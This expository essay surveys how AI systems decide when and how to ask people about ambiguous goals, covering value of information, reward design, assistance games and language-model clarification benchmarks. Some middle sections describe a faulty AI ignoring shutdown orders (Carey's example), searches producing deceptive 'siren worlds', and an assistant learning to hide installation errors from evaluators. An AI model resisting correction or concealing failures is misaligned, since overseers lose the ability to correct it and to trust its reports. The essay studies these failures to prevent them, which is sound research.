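Suppose a system wants to make people happy, and gives a probability of 0.9 to reading A, under which lifelike figures count as happy people. Under reading B, they don't. The bold plan is to build the figures and the safe plan is to play some music:

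| Plan | Reading A (0.9) | Reading B (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the system has to act now, it should choose the safe plan, which has an expected value of 1. If it asks first, it can follow the bold plan under A and the safe plan under B, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. Asking therefore adds 8.1, and the system should ask unless the question's burden on the person is greater than that.

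A question about wind has zero value if the same plan is best whatever the answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) generalises this result. An answer has no positive information value unless it changes the system's beliefs, its estimates of its actions' value, or what the person has authorised it to do.

Many systems instead choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. This can bring back Soares's problem. The system would gain 0.47 bits by asking about lifelike figures, because it is already fairly confident of the answer. If it has no idea whether the person likes wind, it would gain a full bit by asking about that, so it would ask about wind first.

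### Choosing questions about a reward function

In active inverse reward design, a user repeatedly chooses between candidate reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues select questions by information gain, which measures how much the predicted answer varies across the candidate reward functions. It equals the total uncertainty about the answer minus the part that is noise, so a question the user would answer by tossing a coin scores zero.

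The system considered a million candidates for the true reward function. In one test, it chose among 100 flights described by 20 features. In the other, it moved around a ten-by-ten grid containing 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. The researchers measured how much reward the system lost in 100 new environments by not knowing the true reward function.

Finding the best five-option question from a pool of 100 reward functions would require comparing about 75 million combinations. Mindermann and colleagues instead added one option at a time, choosing the most informative addition each time. This took a few hundred evaluations and worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random questions. The selected questions did substantially better than random ones, and their advantage grew over time, probably because a random question is unlikely to address the little uncertainty that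 remains near the end.

The researchers also tried questions in which the user sets the weight of one feature, as if moving a slider, while the others stay fixed. These were effective even though the user could adjust only one weight. They might also be easier to answer than a choice between two reward functions that differ in 20 ways, but nobody tested this on real people.

The score treats all information about the reward function as equally useful. Alice's opinion of an airline that serves none of her routes would count as much as her opinion of overnight flights. This is reasonable preparation for unknown future flights, but it wastes questions when the system already knows which decision it has to make.

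### Trials with language models

A language model can supply the probabilities the calculation needs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate what a user might want and how the user would answer each question. The system asked the best available question as long as its value exceeded a fixed penalty for asking. The tasks included guessing an animal, worth 1 point if correct, and diagnosing a disease, worth 10.

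The method equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In one test with a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while a system that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, asking only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. Dong and colleagues also gave the system its list of possible questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have generated the question about brains itself.

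In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes both the candidate intentions and the questions. On ambiguous factual questions, methods aimed at reducing uncertainty were about as accurate as this method with GPT-5.4-mini, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, the method was used to cook for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of them when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

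Their method also considers what the system could learn by acting first. If a user can easily correct a wrong answer, answering may be better than asking. This wouldn't work for the lifelike figures, since the correction would come after the system had built them.

Both groups mainly used simulated users, and both methods look only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge is short-sighted. Suppose a system is seating two guests, each equally likely to speak only French or only German. Seating them together is worth 10 if they share a language and −20 if they don't, while seating them apart is worth 1. Learning one guest's language leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so each question looks worthless on its own, even though the two answers together are worth 4.5.

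### When the calculation gives no reason to ask

The value of information depends on the system's beliefs, including the wrong ones. In the example of the lifelike figures, let *b* be the probability that the system gives to reading B. Once *b* falls below about 8%, the bold plan looks better than the safe one, and the answer is worth 101*b*. That is about 1 when *b* is 0.01, but only 0.0001 when *b* is one in a million. In the second case, if asking carries a penalty of 0.01, the system will build the figures without asking. If reading B isn't among its hypotheses at all, as with the decoy tank, the question is worth zero. A better prior would fix this, but the system can't find out that it needs one by calculating with its current prior.

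The same weakness affects whether a system will accept correction. Some researchers hope that a machine in an assistance game will let people switch it off, because the machine is uncertain about the reward function and people know more about it. When a person reaches for the switch, that is then good evidence that the machine should stop.

Yudkowsky objects that such a machine would usually do better to learn all it can by observing people and then act on what it has learned. It would then have no further reason to defer to them. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI could benefit from asking about the colour, because it isn't sure what it is. But if it is certain that people want paperclips,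 it has no reason to ask whether they do, and it would dismiss their protests as mistakes.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a worked example using a variant of an assistance game. A number *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52*θ*. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52*θ*:

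| *θ* | Safe action | Risky action, true value | Risky action, according to the faulty system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

A system without the error would play safe and get 1 if it didn't know *θ*. If it learns *θ*, it gets 2 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 1.5, so the answer is worth 0.5. The answer is worth nothing to the faulty system, even though its uncertainty about *θ* is correct, because it rates the risky action higher whatever the answer is.

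The faulty system also ignores an order to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the error coincides with *θ* = 1, the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so the person loses on average, whatever orders they give.

If the programmers instead hard-code the system to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown. Carey shows that this is worth 1 when the system works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the benefit disappears if the system can avoid the situation where the shutdown order applies. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because the system then shuts down even when it is working properly. Carey also tried compensating the system for whatever it would lose by shutting down. This worked if avoiding the button left the system slightly worse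 off, but failed if avoiding it brought even a trivial gain.

### Is it a fault to stop deferring?

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether it is desirable for this kind of deference to depend on uncertainty. One can argue that a system which has correctly learned what people want should sometimes disobey them. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't obey a half-asleep passenger who tells it to stop on a railway crossing. On this view, a fully updated system is dangerous only if it has reached the wrong conclusion, and the fault would then lie in its prior or its hypotheses rather than in the learning itself.

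This reply seems correct, but it doesn't make uncertainty a substitute for an off switch. People want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake, and that is when the system may not defer. Carey points out that the earlier theorems in favour of deference assume that the system's beliefs about *θ* are correct given its evidence. A sign error or a bad prior violates that assumption. A system could avoid the problem by being uncertain about everything that might matter, but Carey considers the necessary reasoning intractable.

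*Human Control* (2023) proves that a system in an assistance game will follow shutdown requests under certain conditions. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the person has observed. The first is hard to meet because real operators often press stop as a precaution.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes not relying on uncertainty for this. It proves that no agent maximising a single reward can meet a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in every one of a certain class of environments with an off switch and a way to tamper with the reward. It therefore gives the agent several ranked rewards, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards above it. A programmer could still make a sign error in a safety reward, but would have less to check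 than in a complete description of human values.

In an interview with AXRP, Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop assistance games, called them primarily an analytical tool. He said that building current systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, because present methods can't track the kinds of uncertainty that a very advanced system would need to represent.

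### Do language models already know what matters?

Soares wrote in 2015 that it might not be obvious to a system that people care more about brains than about mountains. Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, and any recent one would almost certainly get this right. Such a model could rank thousands of possible questions by how much people would care about the answers. It has something like the human prior that Tenenbaum had to build by hand for numbers.

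Choosing which questions to ask was originally hard in large part because systems lacked knowledge of human values, and language models have made that part much easier. A common response is that understanding human values was never the hard part. Soares had already suggested that a system with a good enough model of people might contain this information, and that the difficulty would be getting the system to use it correctly. This is a fair defence of the wider worry about motivation, but choosing questions also depends on having the knowledge.

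Models don't always use their knowledge of people when deciding whether to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the same models with and without the value-of-information procedure. Without it, the models rarely asked, even when they had time to reason, and their answers were less accurate. The procedure added no facts about people, so the models must already have had knowledge that could have prompted a question. A designer can get a model to use that knowledge by making it list several possible intentions and compare plans under each. But their system usually worked with five intentions at a time, and it would assign no value to asking about a sixth.

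A model also can't infer much about a particular person from general knowledge of people. It may have learned that some people avoid dairy, but it has to ask whether this user does. In the kitchen test, a version without examples of other users was good at picking questions. It satisfied roughly as many hidden preferences as a system that always asked, with about one-eleventh as many questions, but it still missed about half of the preferences.

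The harder cases involve distinctions that nobody has written about. Online shops list sizes, colours and prices because people already know what buyers care about, and a language model can learn from those lists. An AI system that finds a new way to carry out a task may create outcomes that differ in ways no one has had a reason to consider. The model might still guess correctly which differences matter, as people often do when they meet something new. But its guesses would be least tested in these cases, and if it wrongly treated a difference as unimportant, the system would act without asking about it.

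## Putting the alternatives to a person

Once a system has found two rival goals and decided the difference is worth asking about, it has to convey it to a person. Yudkowsky's imagined person could describe the categories in words and ask which one the teacher meant. If it were easier, they could instead make new pictures that belong to only one of the categories and ask the teacher to label them.

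For the tank photographs, the system might ask in words, "Did you mean pictures with tanks in them, or dim pictures?" It could instead show a tank in sunshine and ask for a yes or no. Either answer would rule out one of the two hypotheses, but only the verbal question tells the teacher that the system is considering brightness. It also lets a teacher who meant neither rule reply "tanks, but not inflatable ones". The advantage of labelling is that the system doesn't need to describe its hypotheses, only to find a case on which they differ.

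### Turning a learned rule into words

Some systems, like the language model in the kitchen experiment by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, write their hypotheses as sentences and can show them directly to the person. A rule that a neural network learned from pictures exists only as numerical weights, so somebody has to translate it into words. One way is to collect pictures that the network accepts and rejects, and have a person or a language model describe what separates them. Another is to look inside the network with tools called sparse autoencoders, which *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes as linear maps from a language model's internal representations to features that people can interpret.

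A description based on examples can be wrong for the same reason the original goal was unclear. Suppose one head of a network separates cows from camels by checking whether the lower half of the picture is green. All the pictures it accepts happen to show grass, so "animals on grass" fits them. But a person who read that description wouldn't know that the head would also accept a camel on a green carpet.

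One check is to give the description to somebody who hasn't seen the network's answers and have them predict its answers on new pictures. This would catch a bad description, but a good score isn't conclusive, because the predictions could match on 98 pictures out of 100 and miss on the two that matter.

Hypotheses that start out as sentences have a related problem, because the person and the system can read the same sentence differently. Suppose a system asks whether Sally wants "a real strawberry", and the person says yes. If the system takes "real" to mean a physical object rather than a picture, it may still bring her a plastic strawberry.

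### Letting a language model do the asking

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model question people about what they wanted. In their example, somebody who says they like reading about tennis might follow the professional circuit or might want to improve their own serve. A few sample articles might not reveal whether they would enjoy satire about tennis. Li and colleagues sorted the existing ways of specifying a task by two properties and found one combination that nobody had tried:

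| | The person supplies everything at the start | The system asks as it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Ordinary supervised learning | Active learning |
| Free-form language | A written prompt | Generative elicitation |

They formalised the aim as minimising α*C* + β*A*, where *C* is the burden on the person, such as the number of words typed, *A* is how far the system's predictions differ from the person's own judgements, and α and β weight the two. In the experiments, they held the burden roughly fixed by giving each participant five minutes.

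The 388 participants were divided among three tasks. The system had to recommend articles, predict when a person would think it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or work out which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4, a model that has long since been superseded, asked the questions in one of three forms:

- It could invent an example for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. This makes the question concrete and may show people a case they hadn't considered.
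- It could ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether they enjoy articles about health. This covers more ground and is still easy to answer.
- It could ask an open question, such as what their hobbies are and why they enjoy them. This can bring out the most, but it may be too broad or too hard to answer.

Other participants instead wrote a paragraph of instructions, or labelled existing articles in the article task. Afterwards, everyone judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that each person would say yes to each one. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers tracked this score minute by minute, so a method did better if it got useful information early.

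Li and colleagues found that the answers to GPT-4's questions were often more informative than the written instructions or the labels. Participants said that answering took less effort and that the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. The new considerations are encouraging, because the main reason to have a system ask is that people don't think of every relevant case themselves.

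However, the experiment did not test everything a full solution would need. The researchers told GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer, but it didn't keep a list of rival goals and look for cases that would separate them. The researchers wrote the test cases for the bread and email tasks by hand, so the score would not have dropped if both they and GPT-4 had overlooked an important distinction.

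There is other evidence that people describe their goals incompletely. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bond and colleagues, who found that people often left out objectives they later recognised as important, even in strategic decisions for an organisation. The paper also describes two recent successors to generative elicitation. DiscoverLLM trains models to help users turn a vague preference into a definite one, and IntentFlow shows users how particular instructions would affect the result. Molinaro and colleagues propose keeping a lasting record of a person's goals that both the person and the AI can revise. The AI would suggest goals, and the person would decide which ones it should act on.

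### Showing the paths an agent didn't take

An AI agent carrying out a long task may make dozens of assumptions, too many to interrupt the user about each one. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) suggest that the agent should finish the task and then show the user what would have happened under other assumptions. They imagine a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the price against the website, approves it, and has the agent buy the tickets. At the door, the teacher owes a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The teacher didn't catch this by checking the price, because it was correct for state residents. Showing the non-resident price beside it would have revealed the assumption before the purchase.

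A study tested this idea with 48 people and an agent that analysed data. Analysts working with the same data can often make different defensible choices, such as what counts as an outlier, and get very different answers. Participants gave an estimate, saw one or more of the agent's analyses, and then gave a new estimate. Those shown only one analysis saw one with an extreme result. Participants who saw alternatives moved less towards the extreme result and finished closer to the median of all the analyses.

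When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants what they would try next, they rarely came up with specific alternatives. Seeing several paths made the task feel more demanding, but participants also reported slightly more of the kind of mental effort that helps understanding. Showing nine paths rather than three had diminishing returns, and participants reported a little more of this useful effort with three.

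These results support showing people a short list of readings. But the alternatives came from a set that experts had already validated, so the study doesn't show that an agent would have found the right ones itself. Reviewing alternatives afterwards is also safe only when the first result is easy to undo or, like the ticket price, is just an estimate.

Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, makes a similar proposal for law, education and public debate. A model would present several labelled interpretations of a text side by side, with the passages that support each one, so that readers don't take one fluent reading as the settled meaning. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment.

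### Asking about imagined behaviour

For a robot or a game-playing agent, the natural question is often a short film of something it might do. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method called ReQueST that invents such scenes and asks a user to label them. They explain it with the trolley problem. A driver can let a trolley continue on its current track or switch it to another. One possible value system minimises the number of people harmed, and the other refuses to harm somebody by switching:

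| People on current track | People on other track | Minimise harm | Never harm by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Switch | Switch |
| 0 | 5 | Stay | Stay |
| 1 | 5 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 1 | Switch | Stay |

If the training data contain only situations like the top three, both value systems fit. ReQueST tries to construct the fourth. It works as follows:

1. The system explores its environment at random, without a user, and trains a generative model. This model predicts which starting states are likely and how each action changes them.
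2. The system uses the model to invent trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The system then invents new trajectories using the updated networks, and this continues until the user is satisfied with what the networks have learned.
4. An agent plans its actions to maximise the reward that the networks predict.

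To invent a trajectory τ, the system searches for the one that maximises

*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ)

The second term rewards realism, because *p*(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the generative model, and λ sets how much realism matters. The first term, *J*, measures how useful the user's label would be. Ideally this would be the value of information, but that is intractable here, and the system doesn't know where the agent will eventually operate. Reddy and colleagues therefore used four substitutes and generated a separate trajectory for each:

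- *Disagreement.* The system looks for behaviour that its networks label differently. The score is the average divergence of each network's prediction from the group's average prediction. If one network is sure a step is good and another is sure it is unsafe, the score is 1 bit. If both give each label a probability of 50%, it is zero.
- *High predicted reward.* The system shows the user what it currently considers the best behaviour.
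- *Low predicted reward.* It shows what it considers the worst, which adds examples of danger to the training data.
- *Novelty.* It shows behaviour far from anything the user has labelled.

The high-reward queries may reveal a mistake that all the system's networks share, which comparing hypotheses can't do. In the inflatable decoy example, all the remaining hypotheses agreed, so the system never asked. High-reward queries also show people outcomes the system predicts will be excellent. They exposed a shared mistake in a test where an agent had to reach a goal on a square map. The user's demonstrations contained neutral positions in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, at the goal. The networks wrongly inferred that going past the goal into the top right corner would be even better. ReQueST's first high-reward queries were in that corner, and the user labelled them neutral.

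The map also had a trap in the upper right. During training the agent started in the lower left and rarely came near the trap, but in the final test it started beside the trap. Two comparison methods were limited to questions about places the agent had visited. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered one.

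The setting made the task easier for ReQueST. The researchers supplied the model of how the agent moves, so the system didn't have to learn it, and they set λ to zero so that the system could ask about any position on the map. In another test, the system had to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 after starting with examples of 5 to 9, but its generative model had trained on pictures of all ten. This is like giving the tank system some unlabelled photographs of tanks in sunshine. The tests show that a system can choose good questions when it can depict the missing cases, but not that it could depict something absent from all its data.

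Making questions more informative could also make them harder to understand. In a car-racing game, where each state was an image, searching freely produced incomprehensible scenes, like the brightness learner's grey fields of pixels. ReQueST did best there when it showed only scenes that were possible according to its model. On the square map, when the agent started from the same place in training and testing, invented scenes worked no better than real ones, and possibly worse.

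### What the system has to do before it can ask

Asking about imagined behaviour is safer because the agent doesn't need to fall into a trap to find out whether people mind. But Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still enter unsafe states in the first step, when it explores at random to train its generative model. They point out that one model can be used for many later tasks, and suggest training it on safe demonstrations by people instead of random exploration.

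*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tested that suggestion in a three-dimensional world where an agent collects objects. Contractors spent 160 hours moving around safely to produce data for the generative model, then 10 hours giving feedback on imagined trajectories by sketching how the reward should rise and fall over time. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than a standard method, and almost none apart from the contractors' own mistakes. The earlier work had used simulated users, so this was evidence that real people can understand such scenes well enough to judge them. It also shows how much human work the method needed even for a simple task. A model trained only on safe demonstrations might also depict accidents badly, and those are often the scenes that people most need to see.

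### Details that the question omits

Any description of an outcome leaves something out. If outcomes differ in 20 yes-or-no features and a description covers five, it fits 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different outcomes. The person will probably imagine the most ordinary of these and answer about that one. For example, someone asked whether a room full of cheerful people would be good will probably assume, without checking, that the people have minds.

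Pictures and words omit different things. A photograph can't show what a fake sandwich is made of. The sentence "the robot carries the cup across the kitchen" leaves out how close the cup comes to a laptop, which a film would show. A system could use both pictures and words, but it still can't include everything, because people won't read a very long description before answering.

Once a system has identified a difference between two hypotheses, it can at least make sure to mention it. But a system that treats minds as irrelevant has no reason to mention them when it describes the room.

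### Outcomes that look better than they are

The omitted details become more dangerous when a system searches for the outcome that people will rate most highly. Armstrong illustrates this with a thought experiment in which people have forced a malevolent superintelligent AI to describe possible futures honestly, and will bring about any future they approve of. The AI can choose only which futures to present. Because a future world is too vast for people to check completely, the AI looks for one that passes every check and hides terrible suffering in the parts that nobody examines. Armstrong calls such a future a "siren world".

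He then argues that the malevolent AI isn't necessary. Such worlds are among the possibilities, so an ordinary search for whatever scores best on inspection could also find one. More often, it would find what he calls a marketing world, which is optimised for seeming good but contains no deliberate trap. People in the highest-scoring world might spend their time announcing their happiness to an imaginary observer, which people who are really happy don't do.

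The risk of disaster depends on how hard a system searches for a high score. Suppose an inspector would give each of 1,000 plans at least 8 out of 10. Of these, 999 are as good as they look and score below 10, while the remaining plan scores 10 and is a disaster. Picking one of the plans at random gives a 0.1% chance of disaster, but picking the one with the highest score makes disaster certain.

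One objection is that a very convincing world could also be very good. Concealing misery takes effort, so most worlds that look good might actually be good, by a wide margin. That seems right for a handful of ordinary plans. It is less reassuring for a search over an enormous number of possibilities, because the search selects for worlds that impress the inspector, whether they are good or only look good.

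Armstrong's own remedy is to search less. If one random world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren world, then 10¹¹⁰ random worlds would include about ten billion acceptable ones and almost certainly no siren worlds, so people could safely take the first acceptable one they found. He invented these numbers, and nobody knows the real ones. He also suggests considering only the futures that follow from a limited set of realistic decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures. A siren world is unlikely to be among so few, unless one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that optimises for passing inspection.

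ReQueST's high-reward queries come from a search of this kind. As its networks get better at predicting a person's labels, the scene with the highest predicted reward becomes the one the person would most approve of on sight. The 2019 experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated users labelled each step using the true reward function, so no scene could fool them. Queries that maximise disagreement seem safer in this respect, since the system chooses them to separate hypotheses rather than to win approval.

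### What people believe they are judging

Even without a powerful search, people can only judge what they think is happening. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models on people's comparisons. In their example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, then tries and fails to install a package called CUDA. If the log shows the error, the evaluator deducts 5 points. But if the assistant adds an instruction that discards error messages, the log shows only the driver, and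 the evaluator, who doesn't know whether the assistant tried to install CUDA, may give it 1 point. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, the assistant will learn in training to hide its failures.

Their first main theorem shows that this is part of a general pattern. Let *J* be the real average value of a way of behaving, and *J*ₒ the average value that the evaluator believes it has. The evaluator's overestimates average *E*⁺ and the underestimates average *E*⁻, so

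*J*ₒ − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

RLHF maximises *J*ₒ. If the behaviour it produces isn't really the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look the best, then the learned behaviour has a higher *J*ₒ and a lower *J* than the best one. That makes the left side of the equation larger. The right side must be larger too, so *E*⁺ is higher, *E*⁻ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call a higher *E*⁺ deceptive inflation and a lower *E*⁻ overjustification. The hidden error is an example of deceptive inflation. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The theorem assumes that what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees.

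A system that knew what the evaluator believed might still be unable to correct fully for this, and a second theorem describes what it would be missing. Let *G* list the real value of every possible course of events, and let *B* be a matrix that converts these into the values an evaluator would expect after seeing each possible record. A system can learn *BG*, up to a constant, from comparisons between records. If a change *G*′ in the values satisfies *BG*′ = 0, the evaluator would give the same feedback under *G* and *G* + *G*′. The remaining ambiguity is the set of all such changes that some reward function could produce, and more feedback of the same kind would not remove it.

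In the installation example, the log looks the same after a successful CUDA installation whether or not the assistant was discarding error messages. Suppose an evaluator who sees this log thinks the two cases are equally likely, and values a success with normal logging at 6 and a success with hidden errors at 2. Their feedback reflects only the average, 4. Values of 2 for normal logging and 6 for hidden errors would produce the same average, and a system that settled on those would prefer to hide errors. Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account, in four simulated conditions. Ordinary RLHF never learned the best behaviour, while the version that accounted for beliefs learned it in three conditions. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity led that version to hide errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to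 luck, because the feedback there was ambiguous too.

Lang and Forré extended the theory in 2025. People don't form detailed beliefs about everything that happened, so the newer model describes a belief as a list of features and how strongly each one seems to be present. In one of their examples, an evaluator rates samples of computer code. The table gives the features that the evaluator perceives:

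| Sample | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sample D contains a security vulnerability that the evaluator misses, so the vulnerability column is all zeros. The ratings therefore give no information about how much the evaluator cares about vulnerabilities. As with the unseen lava, any weight on vulnerabilities fits the ratings, including one that rewards them.

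Now suppose the system adds a sample E, which is also valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. If the evaluator values validity at 3 and a vulnerability at −8, they rate D at 3 and E at −5. The only difference they perceive between D and E is the vulnerability, so the system can infer its weight, −8. It can then work out that D is also worth −5, although the evaluator rated it 3 because they missed its vulnerability.

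Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator perceives in the samples. A system choosing what to ask therefore needs to show the evaluator enough cases in which they notice each feature that matters, but they don't have to understand every case.

But the system must know what the evaluator perceived. If it thought the evaluator had noticed the vulnerability in D, it would conclude from the rating of 3 that vulnerabilities are harmless. Lang and colleagues prove, however, that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values, provided that no ambiguity remains. Lang and Forré prove that the system can use a richer model of beliefs than the true one, as long as the richer model can represent everything the true one can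 and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

The person could also ask the system questions. An evaluator who could ask "Did you suppress any error messages?" wouldn't have to guess from the log. Lang and colleagues think this would help, but the system would have to report what it knows in terms the person understands. They note that researchers don't yet know how to ensure this.

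## Whether current language models ask

Current language models can write useful questions when someone tells them to. Without that instruction, they usually pick one reading of a request and act on it. How often they ask also depends on the software that runs them. Most of the evidence concerns requests with a missing detail, and very little concerns a system that has the wrong idea of the goal.

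### Chat models usually guess first

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ambiguous requests from a simulated user who had one interpretation in mind. For example, "seniority" in a table of employees could refer to age, rank or joining date. The user had a short list of preferences that together identified the intended interpretation, and revealed a preference only if the model asked about it or gave an answer that violated it. If a question concerned nothing on the list, the user told the model to use its best judgement.

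The researchers counted wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions, and called a conversation clean if it contained none of them. When the prompt didn't mention ambiguity, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly answered at once and made about one wrong assumption per conversation. The table gives the share of clean conversations for GPT-5.4 under different instructions:

| Instruction | Factual questions | Database queries | Charts |
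|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 24.6% | 17.4% | 29.6% |
| A prompt refined using past mistakes | 39.5% | 44.8% | 32.0% |

The low figures in the top row partly reflect the design of the test. Each request appears once for every interpretation, so the 1,142 factual questions make 3,649 cases. A model that always answers without asking, and assumes a single interpretation each time, can therefore be right on its first response in at most 31% of cases. GPT-5.4 came close to that limit and could have done much better only by asking.

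Telling the model to ask reduced wrong assumptions on factual questions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but made conversations more than twice as long. The model repeated questions and asked about things the user didn't care about, and its final accuracy fell slightly. The refined prompt worked better. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 600 conversations for recurring mistakes and wrote instructions to prevent them. More than half of the conversations using this prompt still contained an error, and it may do less well on other tasks because the 600 conversations came from the same three tests.

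Comparing hypotheses can also produce too many questions. The ClarifyGPT method writes several programs for the same request and asks about cases where they behave differently. According to *CONTRA* (2026), many of its questions are unnecessary. An unnecessary question might be one the request already answers or one with no bearing on the task. CONTRA filters the candidate questions and uses each answer to choose the next one or stop. With coding agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, it had the highest F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary questions.

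### What happens when models are told to ask

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) studied users who leave out part of their goal because they have a false belief about the system's situation. In their example, a user tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the user's checking account, causing overdraft fees.

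The experiments used planning problems, such as stacking blocks. Each model was given the stated goals, the actual starting situation, what the user believed that situation to be, and the plan the user expected. It had to name all the user's goals, including the unstated ones. No model asked a question before answering. This is only weak evidence that models tend not to ask, because the prompt called for a single answer.

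In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and a DeepSeek model that knew the goals played the user and answered them. On the block-stacking problems, Gemma-4-26B's share of fully correct responses rose from 13% to 42%. Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 19% to 27%, but it got worse on the other four kinds of problem. The simulated user's answers may have led it to guess too many goals, since the share of its responses that included goals the user didn't have rose from 11% to 36%. The simulated user also made mistakes and sometimes listed the goals outright, which left the model little to work out. The models tested were all fairly small open models, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

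*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Each project began with an incomplete request, and the coding agent was instructed to clarify important details with a simulated client before starting work. A second AI model checked the client's replies for accuracy.

After the conversation, the researchers made two copies of what the agent had learned. One copy built the software, which had to pass every acceptance test. The other answered questions about what the client wanted, so that the questions couldn't give the first copy hints.

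| Model | Projects that passed every test | Score on understanding the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |

Among the nine models, those that understood the requirements better also tended to build better software. The best models found out most of what they needed to know, at least when they were told to ask and the client always replied. The original conversations between clients and freelancers suggest that asking early makes sense. When requirements emerged after the initial request, on average 69% of them appeared in the first quarter of the conversation.

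Li and colleagues contrast their test with Ambig-SWE, an earlier experiment by Vijayvargiya and co-authors on fixing software bugs. Vijayvargiya's group let an agent question a simulated person who had reported the bug, and measured how much information the agent obtained and whether its fix passed the tests. They found that models had trouble telling incomplete reports from complete ones, but that the answers helped a great deal when the models did ask.

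Clarification also seems to help with less technical work. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had four models look for ambiguities in 30 business scenarios and had people resolve those ambiguities. The models then gave better advice, and they improved most at respecting each scenario's constraints.

### Agents that act before asking

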